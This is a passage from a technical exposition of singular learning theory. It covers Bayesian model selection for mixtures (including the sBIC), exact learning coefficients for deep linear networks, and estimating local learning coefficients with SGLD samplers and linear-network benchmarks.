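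The penalty for merging rises with r because a merged component must match all r parameters of its partner to within about n^(−1/4). An empty component can take any parameter values, so its penalty depends only on how much probability the prior puts on tiny weights. For components with many parameters, the uniform prior is therefore well inside the range where the extra component empties.

The theorem requires the components to be smooth and, in a technical sense, distinguishable, but the parameter set need not be compact. It does not cover the case where some α_j are below r/2 and others above it, or the case where all of them equal r/2. Rousseau and Mengersen conjecture that there is no stable limit in the second case. In the two-normal example, though, the calculation above suggests that the spare component's weight does tend to zero in that case, at a logarithmic rate.

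Rousseau and Mengersen suggest α = 1/2 for components with one or two parameters, and the review *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) recommends the same value without restricting the number of parameters. For components with a single parameter, 1/2 is exactly the threshold, where the theorem does not apply, so a somewhat smaller value would be safer.

Their simulations agree with the theory. They fitted a two-component mixture to samples of 100 to 5,000 points from a single normal distribution, using a Gibbs sampler, which redraws one group of unknowns at a time. With unit variances and α = 1, the weights stayed unstable at every sample size, while the component means moved closer to zero. With two-dimensional normals, whose components have more than two parameters, one component was effectively empty. Results for samples of 100 points were less clear.

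When the extra components empty, the posterior is easier to interpret and analysts can use it to estimate the number of groups. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) proposes fitting a mixture with too many components and a small α, then counting those that hold any data. It also reports that for some values of k the posterior contained several redundant, closely overlapping groups, as one would expect when the odds in favour of emptying grow only as a small power of n.

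A Dirichlet process mixture, which has infinitely many components, needs no such choice. It is the limit of M-component mixtures in which each weight has the setting α/M, which falls below any fixed threshold as M grows. *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (2026) proves a corresponding concentration result for every α.

### What a second component costs

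Many analysts would instead fit a one-component and a two-component model separately and compare their free energies. The one-component model is regular with a single parameter, so its learning coefficient λ is 1/2. If the data come from one normal distribution and the prior on the weight is uniform, the two-component model has λ = 3/4, so its penalty is larger by ¼ log n. The BIC adds ½ log n per parameter, so under the BIC the two extra parameters increase the penalty by log n. At 1,000 examples, the theory gives odds of about 5.6 to 1 for the smaller model, up to a constant factor, while the BIC gives 1,000 to 1.

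Penalizing the extra component too heavily does no harm when the smaller model is right, but when a second component really exists, it takes more data to detect it. Drton and Plummer cite earlier findings that the BIC tends to select too few mixture components.

Replacing 3/2 by 3/4 in the formula would not solve the problem. If the truth has two distinct components, the two-component model is regular around each solution, and λ is 3/2. The right penalty therefore depends on the true number of components, which is what the analyst wants to find out. Estimating the truth first and looking up its coefficient would not work either. The coefficient jumps from 3/4 to 3/2 as soon as the components differ at all, and the best-fitting mixture almost always has two different components with positive weights, so using its coefficient would reproduce the BIC.

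### Averaging over the possible truths

Drton and Plummer's singular Bayesian information criterion (sBIC) averages over the possible answers. Let λ_ij be the coefficient of the i-component model when the truth has j components. In the example, λ₁₁ = 1/2, λ₂₁ = 3/4 and λ₂₂ = 3/2. The approximate probability that model i gives the data, if the truth has j components, is

L_ij = (maximum likelihood of model i) × n^(−λ_ij),

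with an extra factor (log n)^(m−1) when the multiplicity is above 1. The one-component model has only one possible truth, so its score is L₁ = L₁₁. The score of the two-component model is a weighted average of L₂₁ and L₂₂. The weights should be the posterior probabilities of the two models, but these are the unknowns that the criterion is supposed to approximate. Drton and Plummer therefore use the scores themselves as weights:

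L₂ = (L₁L₂₁ + L₂L₂₂)/(L₁ + L₂).

The unknown L₂ appears on both sides of the equation. Multiplying out gives a quadratic with exactly one positive solution, and the criterion is the logarithm of that solution. With more components, the same step gives each model's score in turn from the scores of the smaller models.

For 10,000 examples, the result depends on how much the second component raises the maximum log-likelihood:

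| Gain in log-likelihood | Odds from the BIC | Odds from the sBIC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,350 to 1 for one component | 2 to 1 for one component |
| 5 | 67 to 1 for one component | 3.4 to 1 for two |
| 12 | 16 to 1 for two | 135 to 1 for two |
| 25 | 7.2 million to 1 for two | 7.2 million to 1 for two |

The sBIC selects two components once the gain exceeds about 3.0, while the BIC requires 9.2. When the evidence for a second component is very strong, L₂₂ dominates the average and the two criteria agree.

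Drton and Plummer derived the equations heuristically, but they proved that, under their conditions, the probability of selecting the smallest correct model tends to 1 and the sBIC differs from the logarithm of the true marginal likelihood by a bounded amount. One condition is that the likelihood ratio between two correct models stays bounded as n grows. Hartigan showed that this can fail for normal mixtures with unbounded means. The BIC also eventually selects the right model in many singular problems, so the sBIC's practical advantage is at moderate sample sizes.

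Their largest experiments use latent class analysis, in which each person belongs to an unobserved class that determines the chance of a "yes" on each of several questions. One setting had eight questions and four equal-sized classes. With 100 people per data set, the BIC selected the correct number of classes in 53 of 100 data sets, and one version of the sBIC did so in all 100.

That version set a constant corresponding to the Dirichlet α at 4.5, slightly above the threshold r/2 = 4. The criterion used upper bounds in place of exact coefficients, and no prior that is positive on the other parameters could give coefficients as large as this setting implies. With the constant at 4, the sBIC was right in 96 data sets. At 1, which corresponds to a uniform prior on the weights, it almost always chose six classes, the maximum allowed. In another setting with fifteen questions and three well-separated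 classes, the BIC was right every time, but at 50 people the sBIC with a constant of r/2 was right in only 82 of 100 data sets. The constant is therefore partly a tuning choice, and the good results do not show that following the Bayesian calculation more exactly always improves selection.

The experiments also show why advice on α depends on the task. A small α helps when an analyst fits one large mixture and wants the spare components to empty. When the analyst compares separate models, though, a small α means that the free energy barely penalises a large model that can reproduce a smaller one. In the two-normal example, λ₂₁ approaches 1/2 as α approaches zero, which removes most of the penalty for the unnecessary component. For comparing models, Drton and Plummer recommend an α of at least r/2.

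In *Some comments about A Bayesian criterion for singular models*, Robert and Rousseau (2016) object that the coefficients have to be known in advance, which limits the problems the sBIC can handle. They also find it puzzling to invoke Bayesian principles for a score that is at best an approximation. The latent class experiments show that bounds on the coefficients partly answer the first objection. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* estimates the free energy by sampling, so it doesn't need the coefficients.

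### Other models with hidden variables

Exact coefficients are available for several other models of this type. For a mixture of i binomial distributions where i − 1 would suffice, Drton and Plummer quote λ = i − 5/4, provided each count comes from enough trials. With two components this is 3/4, the same as for the mixture of two normals.

In factor analysis, Drton and colleagues consider p measurements and a model with k hidden factors when the truth has only r factors. For typical truths of this kind they find

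λ = [p(k + 2) + r(p − k + 1)]/4, with m = 1.

For a model with six measurements and two factors, when one factor would be enough, λ is 7.25, while half the model's dimension is 8.5. The coefficient can be even smaller for special true distributions with one factor. The sBIC needs these values to choose the number of factors.

In the item response model of Suzuki and colleagues, each test-taker has an ability, and each question has a difficulty and a discrimination. The discrimination sets how strongly the chance of a correct answer depends on ability. With ten questions, five test-takers and one ability fixed at zero, the model has 24 parameters. If every question has a nonzero discrimination and the abilities are not all equal, λ = 11.5, just 0.5 below the regular value of 12. The difference comes from one free direction in the parameters. For example, doubling all the discriminations while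 halving all the abilities and difficulties leaves every probability unchanged.

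## Linear networks, where the coefficient is known exactly

A linear network with two layers has the same kind of freedom as the item response model, but on a larger scale. It computes

y = BAx + noise,

where the matrix A takes N inputs to H hidden units and B takes the hidden units to M outputs. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. H hidden units limit the rank of BA to H, so statisticians call the model reduced-rank regression.

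Suppose the true matrix C has rank r and the inputs vary in every direction. With Gaussian noise, K lies between two constant multiples of the sum of the squared entries of BA − C. The learning coefficient therefore depends only on the volume of pairs (A, B) whose product BA is close to C.

### Where the free directions come from

Replacing A and B with GA and BG⁻¹, for any invertible H×H matrix G, leaves their product unchanged. If all three widths are 4, the network has 32 weights, and varying G gives 16 directions in which the loss stays constant. When C has rank 4, there are no other such directions. The loss is quadratic in the remaining 16 directions, so λ = 8, half the value of 16 for a regular model with 32 parameters.

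If C is zero, there are more ways to fit it. The network can set A to zero and leave B free, or the reverse. It can also divide the work, with A sending every input into a plane inside the four-dimensional hidden space and B sending that plane to zero. Choosing the plane takes 4 parameters, placing the four columns of A in it takes 8, and B keeps 8 free entries. This leaves 20 free directions and 12 that raise the loss. The same count works for any rank of A:

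| Rank of A | Highest possible rank of B | Directions that raise the loss | Local λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 16 | 8 |

The local coefficients hold at typical points of each family, where B has its highest possible rank. All five families fit perfectly, but the posterior odds for the even split over A = 0 grow like n².

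### The formula for two layers

Aoyagi (2005), in *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, a paper written with Watanabe, gave the coefficient for every combination of widths and rank. Let e₁ = N − r, e₂ = H − r and e₃ = M − r be the amounts by which the input, hidden and output widths exceed the true rank. Then

λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + R,

where R depends on the three excesses:

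| Case | R | m |
|---|---|---|
| No excess is larger than the other two together, and their sum is even | (2e₁e₂ + 2e₁e₃ + 2e₂e₃ − e₁² − e₂² − e₃²)/8 | 1 |
| The same, but their sum is odd | the same expression plus 1/8 | 2 |
| e₃ > e₁ + e₂ | e₁e₂/2 | 1 |
| e₁ > e₂ + e₃ | e₂e₃/2 | 1 |
| e₂ > e₁ + e₃ | e₁e₃/2 | 1 |

The first term of λ comes from learning C. Matrices of rank r form a set of dimension r(M + N − r), and each dimension adds ½ to λ. R comes from keeping the rest of the product at zero. After a change of coordinates, the rest is a smaller linear network whose widths are the three excesses and whose true matrix is zero.

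In the first two cases, the way to produce zero with the fewest constraints on the weights is to split those constraints between the layers, as in the example above. If the sum of the excesses is odd, two splits tie for the fewest constraints, which raises the multiplicity m to 2. If the output excess is very large, the spare hidden units have many output weights and few input weights, so setting their input weights to zero requires the fewest constraints. If the input excess is very large, setting their output weights to zero does. If the hidden layer is very wide, λ simplifies to MN/2, the value for a regression that fits the M×N matrix directly, and adding more hidden units leaves λ unchanged.

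### What a low-rank truth saves

With all widths equal to 4, half the parameter count is 16. The formula gives much smaller values:

| True rank | λ | m | λ with only r hidden units | Growth of the odds over a single 4×4 matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 | n² |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | n log n |
| 2 | 7.5 | 1 | 6 | √n |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 7.5 | log n |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 8 | none |

The last column compares the network with an ordinary regression on a 4×4 matrix. Both models can represent the same functions, but the regression is regular and has λ = 8 whatever the truth is. The network has no advantage if the truth has full rank. If the truth has rank 2, the odds at 10,000 examples favour the network by about 100 to 1, up to a constant factor, and its expected prediction error is lower in the ratio of the coefficients, 7.5 to 8.

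Most of the gap between 16 and these values comes from the matrix G, which is free whatever the rank. Only the amount by which a value falls below 8 reflects a preference for low rank. This preference exists before any data arrive. If the weights are drawn from a smooth prior, the probability that BA is within a small distance δ of a given full-rank matrix shrinks like δ¹⁶, while for the zero matrix it shrinks like δ¹². Multiplying two matrices thus concentrates the prior near products of low rank, although a random product still has rank 4 with probability one.

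The preference is also only partial. A network with r hidden units, just enough to represent a truth of rank r, has λ = 6 when r = 2 and λ = 0 when r = 0. The wider network has λ = 7.5 and λ = 6 for the same two truths. Under Bayesian averaging, spare hidden units add a smaller penalty than their parameter count suggests, but an analyst who knew the rank would still do better with the narrower network.

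### More layers

In 2024 Aoyagi extended the formula to a product of any number of matrices. Aoyagi (2025), in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, restates it and adds bias terms. List the excess of every layer's width over r, including the input and output layers, in increasing order. Keep the first ℓ + 1 of them, where ℓ is the largest number for which their sum S is at least ℓ times the largest one kept. Then

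λ = r(M + N − r)/2 + ¼[S²/ℓ − Q + a(ℓ − a)/ℓ] and m = a(ℓ − a) + 1,

where Q is the sum of the squares of the excesses kept, and a is the remainder when S is divided by ℓ, or ℓ if it divides exactly. Giving every unit a bias adds only M/2 to λ, because the output biases can absorb the effect of all the others.

Sufficiently wide layers do not enter the formula for λ. For a true matrix of zero and layers of widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13, the formula uses only the first four widths and gives λ = 19.5. Making the last two layers wider would not change this value.

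When all widths are 4, the formula gives:

| Matrices | Weights | Half the weights | λ, rank 0 | λ, rank 1 | λ, rank 2 | λ, rank 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | 6 | 7 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 3 | 48 | 24 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 800 | 5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 8 |

Adding layers makes the preference for low rank somewhat stronger, until the coefficient stops changing. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, calculate λ for equal widths w and a true matrix of zero. It is w²/2 for a single matrix and w(w + 1)/4 for w or more matrices, so depth can reduce the coefficient of a wide network by about half at most.

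*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) applied Aoyagi's formula to random linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ fell with depth while the parameter count rose. Furman and Lau drew each width at random between 100 and 2,000, so a deeper network was more likely to contain a narrow layer. A narrow layer lowers λ by itself, which probably explains part of the fall.

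Unlike λ, the multiplicity m keeps growing with depth. With one unit per layer and a true value of zero, the network is a product of L numbers, and K is proportional to (a₁a₂⋯a_L)². λ is 1/2 for any L, but m equals L. If each factor is uniform between −1 and 1, a single factor has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of zero, while a product of ten has a 98% chance. For the product of ten, the volume law with exponent 1/2 holds only at much smaller errors.

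For a hundred 4×4 matrices and a true matrix of zero, m is 385. At a million examples, λ log n is 69 and (m − 1) log log n is about 1,010, so the free energy formula would give a large negative penalty, a sign that a million examples are far too few for the formula to apply. The bounded λ of very deep networks is a correct limit, but it is of little use for estimating their free energy at realistic sample sizes.

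### Why half the codimension is enough

Aoyagi's proof derives a formula for λ by resolving the singularities. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi set out to understand this formula and found a simpler description: for linear networks, λ is exactly half the codimension of the optimal set. The codimension is the number of parameters minus the set's dimension. In general, λ is at most half the codimension.

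They first changed the basis in every layer. Any sequence of matrices then splits into separate strands, each of which carries one direction of signal from one layer to a later one, where it stops. The product is zero when no strand runs from the input to the output. There are only finitely many strand patterns, and each has a codimension that one can calculate, so finding the largest family of solutions becomes a minimisation over whole numbers. The table of ranks of A above is this calculation for two matrices. Comparing the minimum with Aoyagi's formula showed that λ is half of it. (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi also restate the multiplicity, but their version lacks the final + 1 and can give zero, which is impossible.)

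Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call deep linear networks "mildly singular" because λ equals its upper bound, half the codimension of the optimal set. A small λ in these networks is therefore due only to the high dimension of the optimal set. The loss a²b⁴ from the hand-worked examples is less mildly singular, with λ = 1/4 against a bound of 1/2, since its optimal set has codimension 1.

The calculation also showed, unexpectedly, that the order of the layer widths does not affect λ if the true matrix is zero. A network with widths 2, 2 and 3 has 10 weights, and one with widths 2, 3 and 2 has 12, but both have λ = 2. All these results concern the smallest coefficient over the whole optimal set. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect the codimension rule to hold at each solution too, but they leave the proof to later work.

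### With a nonlinear activation

Exact values are much scarcer once the hidden units are nonlinear. For one hidden layer of tanh units and a single input, Aoyagi found the coefficient in 2009. For several inputs, Aoyagi later obtained upper bounds, and *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* extends such bounds to other smooth activations, including swish. (The three layers are the input, hidden and output layers.)

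The 2026 bound depends on how many terms fit within a fixed total. Suppose the true function is zero and the network has H tanh units, one input and one output. The total is the number of input weights, H. We add the powers in the Taylor series of tanh (1, 3, 5 and so on), using each once and starting with the smallest, until the sum reaches H. We can use at most H powers, and the last may be a fraction of a power. The bound on λ is half the number of powers used, including any fraction.

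With four units, the budget of 4 buys the items priced 1 and 3, so the bound is 1. Half the parameter count is 4. A volume estimate shows where the bound comes from. The network's output is

(Σ aᵢbᵢ)x − (Σ aᵢbᵢ³)x³/3 + …,

and for K to be of order ε, each coefficient must be of order √ε. If the four input weights are of order ε^(1/6), the cubic and higher terms are already small enough. Such weights take up a volume of order ε^(4/6). The linear coefficient is then typically of order ε^(1/6), so bringing it down to √ε costs a further factor of ε^(1/3). The total volume is of order ε, which gives λ ≤ 1.

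Here the bound equals Aoyagi's exact value, as it does for tanh networks with one input in general. For one and two units it gives 1/2 and 2/3, matching the values in earlier sections. For a hundred units, 100 is the sum of the ten odd numbers from 1 to 19, and each of these adds 1/2 to the bound, so λ is only 5 for a network with 200 weights.

When the true function requires some of the units, a spare unit can either have all its weights at zero or copy a unit that is in use. In a tanh network with one input and one output, copying gives the smaller coefficient for up to eight spare units. The two options give the same coefficient at nine, and zero weights give the smaller one for ten or more.

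The bound is not always exact. When the activation is σ(x) = x, the network is linear, and for widths of 4 and a true matrix of zero, the bound is 8 but the exact value is 6. The proof of the bound uses solutions with zero output weights and input weights in general position, which correspond to the last row of the table of ranks of A, so it does not cover the even split between the two layers. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* suggests looking for sharper bounds at input weights that are not in general position.

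Aoyagi's 2025 paper also covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It divides the inputs into regions by which units are active, so the network is linear within each region.

### Why exact values are rare

Hironaka's theorem guarantees that a resolution exists, but finding one for a whole family of networks is hard. Aoyagi points out that algebraic geometers have studied these thresholds mainly over the complex numbers, where they behave differently. The singularities of learning models are also not isolated, so a calculation has to cover every place where families of solutions meet.

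A standard shortcut uses the Newton polyhedron to calculate λ from the exponents in K alone. It can fail when terms cancel, which is common in learning models. For example, K = (a − b)² has the same exponents as a² + ab + b², which has λ = 1. But (a − b)² is zero along a line, and its λ is 1/2.

Linear networks avoid much of this difficulty because the next layer can undo any invertible change of basis in a hidden layer. With tanh units, it can undo only reorderings and sign flips of the units, so the solutions do not reduce to a finite list of strand patterns. In 2024 Furman and Lau wrote that nobody had calculated the coefficient of a deep nonlinear network, although the convolutional ReLU networks in Watanabe's review are an exception. For this reason they, like Lau and colleagues, used deep linear networks to check their sampling estimates against known values.

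## Estimating the coefficient of a trained network

Exact coefficients are rarely known outside linear networks, so researchers usually estimate λ by sampling parameters near the trained one and measuring how much the loss rises. The method builds on Watanabe's widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC, 2013), which approximates the free energy with a single posterior average.

### One average instead of an integral

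The tempered posterior multiplies the log-likelihood by a factor β, the inverse temperature. At β = 0 it is the prior, and at β = 1 it is the ordinary posterior. Let

F(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

F(0) is zero because the prior integrates to one, and F(1) is the free energy. The derivative of F at any β is the average of nL_n(w) over the tempered posterior at that β. Integrating this average from β = 0 to β = 1 gives the free energy, but requires sampling separately at many temperatures.

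One run is enough at the right temperature. A larger β concentrates the posterior on better-fitting parameters, so the average of nL_n falls steadily as β rises, and it equals the free energy at exactly one β. To find that β, ignore sampling noise and logarithmic factors. The integral is then proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w₀))(nβ)^(−λ), and differentiating minus its logarithm gives

average of nL_n(w) ≈ nL_n(w₀) + λ/β.

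The free energy is about nL_n(w₀) + λ log n, and the average of nL_n(w) over the posterior at inverse temperature β is about nL_n(w₀) + λ/β. The two expressions agree at β = 1/log n for any λ, so we can choose β without knowing λ. Watanabe proved that they agree to leading order for singular models with sampled data.

The coin from the first section provides a test. With 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, β is 0.145 and the tempered average of nL_n is 614.29, while the exact free energy is 614.18. Subtracting the minimum nL_n, 610.86, from the tempered average and dividing by log n gives 0.495, close to the true coefficient of 1/2.

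### Keeping the sampler near one solution

The WBIC averages over the whole posterior, and no sampler can visit every basin of a large network. Lau and colleagues therefore add a Gaussian pull towards the trained parameter w*, so that the sampler draws from a density proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²).

A larger γ keeps the draws closer to w*. The estimate of the local coefficient is then

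λ̂ = nβ[average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], with β = 1/log n.

It is small if the loss barely rises when the parameters move around near w*.

On a quadratic loss the formula should return d/2. Suppose that w* is the minimum and that the loss has second derivative h_i along direction i. The density is then Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh_i + γ) in that direction, and the average rise in loss is half of h_i times this variance. Adding up the directions gives

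λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ).

If γ is much smaller than every nβh_i, the curvatures cancel and each term of the sum is nearly 1, so λ̂ is close to d/2, the correct value. A completely free direction has h = 0 and correctly contributes nothing.

The pull makes the estimate too low when some directions are very shallow. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,400, so at γ = 1 a direction with curvature 0.000014 contributes 1/4 instead of 1/2, as if it were partly free. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimate converges to the true local coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, but they leave the proof and the exact conditions to later work.

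### Running the sampler

A standard sampler would compute the gradient over all the training data at every step. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh introduced in 2011, uses a random batch of m examples instead. Each step changes w by

Δw = (ε/2)[−nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance ε,

where L_m is the average loss on the batch and ε is the step size. Without the noise, this would be ordinary SGD with learning rate εnβ/2 and a weak pull towards w*. The noise stops the chain from settling at the minimum and makes it spread out over the tempered posterior.

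In practice an estimate involves these steps:

1. Choose w*, usually the parameter at the end of training or at a saved checkpoint, and compute its loss on the full data set.
2. Set β = 1/log n. A larger nβ examines a smaller neighbourhood, where λ̂ is closer to the limiting exponent, but the posterior is narrower and the sampler needs smaller steps.
3. Set γ. Lau and colleagues recommend values from 1 to 10. A small γ may let the chain escape to another solution, and a large one hides the shape of the loss.
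4. Choose the batch size. Small batches are cheap but add noise of their own. With a million examples, ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and per-example gradients with standard deviation 1, batches of 500 add about 5% to the variance of the injected noise, and batches of 32 add about 80%.
5. Choose the step size, which Lau and colleagues consider the most important setting. If it is too small the chain does not spread out in time and λ̂ is too low. If it is too large λ̂ is too high, or the chain diverges.
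6. Choose the number of steps, the number of chains and the burn-in, the early part of each chain to discard. Longer chains reduce underestimation. Extra chains reveal how much the estimate varies, at the full cost of another run each.
7. Run the chains and plot the loss at each step. It should rise from its starting value and then level off. If it is still rising slowly, the chain needs more steps.
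8. Average the loss over the steps after burn-in, subtract L_n(w*) and multiply by nβ.

The sampler has to compute the batch losses anyway to get the gradients, so averaging them costs nothing extra.

For a quadratic direction with full-data gradients, we can calculate the effect of the step size exactly. The table uses the settings from the largest networks in the next section: a million examples, ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps, of which only the last 5,000 count.

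| Curvature h | Contribution to λ̂ (correct value 0.50) |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | diverges |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 |

Each step overshoots in steep directions, which widens the spread, while the chain ends before it can spread out in shallow ones. If a network's curvatures cover a much wider range than about 0.1 to 100, no single step size works unless the chain is much longer.

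Lau and colleagues suggest choosing the step size with a check from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses full-data gradients and accepts or rejects each step with a calculated probability. SGLD accepts every step, but the average of this probability still indicates how large the numerical errors are. They aim for an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average means the step size should be reduced, although their paper mistakenly says the opposite.

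### Calibration on linear networks

Furman and Lau tested the estimator on random deep linear networks, for which Aoyagi's formula gives the coefficient. They gave each network a random number of layers, random widths and standard normal weights, and with probability one half they reduced each weight matrix to a random lower rank. The inputs were uniform between −10 and 10, and the outputs were the network's own, without noise. Lau and colleagues include the same experiments.

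| Parameters, roughly | Hidden layers | Widths | Examples | Step size | Steps | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 93 |
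| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 54 |

All runs used γ = 1, batches of 500 and a burn-in of 90%. Furman and Lau report that the estimates follow the exact coefficients at every size, but they plot the relative errors without giving the numbers. They tuned the step size for each size class, not for each network. Some chains diverged, and others had low acceptance probabilities, which suggests poor estimates. Chen and colleagues' estimates for the polygon networks were 6% to 16% too high, which gives some idea of the error on a small nonlinear model.

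The comparison is also flawed because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest coefficient over all perfect fits, while the sampler started at a random one, whose local coefficient can be larger. For two 4×4 matrices and a true matrix of zero, the formula gives 6, but a typical solution with A = 0 has a local coefficient of 8, so a correct estimate there would look a third too high.

A second set of runs started from parameters that SGD had found in 50,000 training steps. Lau and colleagues had worried about using the training data twice, once to find w* and again to measure the loss around it, but they saw no harm in the results. For noisy data and a regular model, the trained parameter is a better starting point than the true parameter, because the true parameter does not minimise the empirical loss. Starting from it makes λ̂ too small by a fraction 1/log n on average, which is 7% at a million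 examples.

Furman and Lau also compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of twenty units, for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. The estimates were nearly identical, and SGLD was far faster on the larger data sets. The agreement suggests that using batches of 32 introduced little error in this network, but the network's exact coefficient is unknown, so neither estimate could be checked against it.

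Another test rescaled adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors covering eight orders of magnitude, which leaves the function unchanged, and λ̂ stayed the same within its error. Plain SGLD would need impractically small steps here, so the test gave each group of weights its own step size, set by hand from the known rescaling factor. This largely builds the invariance into the sampler.

### How estimates go wrong

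A negative λ̂, like some of those for the polygon networks, means that the chain reached lower losses than L_n(w*), often because w* was not at a minimum. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025), like Lau and colleagues, defines the local coefficient only at a local minimum of the expected loss. On a quadratic loss with a weak pull, starting above the minimum lowers λ̂ by nβ times the excess loss. With a million examples, an excess of 0.001 lowers it by 72. This would make the estimate negative in a small network, but in a large one the estimate could stay positive and the error could go unnoticed.

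A chain that starts at a good minimum can also drift into a region of lower loss, and the plotted loss then falls below its starting value. Lau and colleagues suggest smaller steps, a shorter chain or a larger γ. But smaller steps and shorter chains may miss part of the neighbourhood, and a large γ can outweigh the gradient of the loss.

Furman and Lau avoided the problem when following a linear network through training by replacing the training outputs with the network's own outputs at w*, which makes w* a perfect fit. In their experiments, the estimate rose each time the training loss dropped and the network moved to a matrix of higher rank. The drawback is that λ̂ now measures the complexity of the function the network currently computes, as if that function were the truth.

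The choice of γ matters even at an exact minimum, because γ determines which other solutions count as nearby. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) makes the same point about the radius of the ball in the definition of the local coefficient. For example, the loss a²b⁴ has a local coefficient of 1/2 at the perfect fit a = 0, b = 1. With a million examples, a perfect sampler returns 0.50 when γ = 100, but when γ = 1 it moves along the valley a = 0 to the more degenerate line b = 0 and returns about 0.25.

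An actual SGLD chain would return about 0.50 at either setting. With a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁸, it moves only about 0.03 along the valley in 50,000 steps, and the pull at γ = 1 removes only 0.05% of any displacement over that many steps. In the largest calibration runs, chain length therefore probably did more than γ to keep the samples local along free directions. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) consider the question of what determines a chain's "effective support" central to explaining why these samplers work.

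Even a perfect sampler at the right minimum does not give the limiting exponent exactly. For a²b² on the square from the hand-worked examples, without sampling noise or a pull, λ̂ would be 0.39 at ten thousand examples, 0.42 at a million and 0.44 at a hundred million. The multiplicity keeps it below its limit of 0.5. Random variation between data sets can also fade slowly. In Watanabe's expansion, its effect on λ̂ shrinks like 1/√(log n), so going from a thousand examples to a million reduces it by a factor of only 1.4.

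### A benchmark for samplers

Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the standard convergence proofs for SGLD do not cover these networks. The proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from the minimum, but the loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows too fast when N is 2 or more. For example, with the loss w⁴ and the settings of the curvature table, a chain that got beyond |w| = 26 would overshoot the minimum by more at every step and diverge. Chains that start at a minimum normally stay far from such regions, but no theorem yet guarantees accurate local samples.

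They therefore built a benchmark from linear networks with equal widths in every layer. Using the results of Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, they calculated the local coefficient at the solution where each chain starts, which removes the flaw in the earlier calibration. Some chains started at the most degenerate solutions, in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Others started at random solutions, which are usually less degenerate, in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters, because the exact calculation is too slow for larger ones. Each experiment covered 100 problems, with a million examples and one chain of 50,000 steps per problem.

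They compared plain SGLD with four variants. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD adjust each weight's step size to the recent size of its gradients, so flat directions get longer steps. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but on the 10-million-parameter networks a significant fraction of plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. Their advantage was clearest at 1 and 10 million parameters, narrower at 100 million and less certain at 100,000. As in the earlier calibration, the errors appear only in plots.

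Accuracy also depended on the type of solution. On the small networks, plain SGLD gave accurate estimates at random solutions but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones, and larger steps mostly produced more failures. The multiplicity explains little of the underestimate, since it should lower the estimate by less than 1 at these sizes, while most of the true coefficients are above 100. A more likely cause is that chains spread slowly in directions where the loss is flatter than quadratic. The adaptive samplers systematically overestimated the coefficient at random solutions, and Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for this. SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall on these small networks.

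Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend RMSProp-SGLD, partly because its failures are obvious. Above a certain step size, its loss plot shows large spikes and its estimates exceed d/2 by orders of magnitude, whereas Adam-SGLD gets worse gradually. In a small attention-only transformer, plain SGLD sometimes returned plausible but inaccurate values with no warning sign.

These tests are also limited because they all use linear networks, where λ is always half the codimension of the optimal set. They include no solutions like those of a²b⁴, where λ is less than half the codimension, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on networks with that kind of degeneracy.

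### Differences between similar networks

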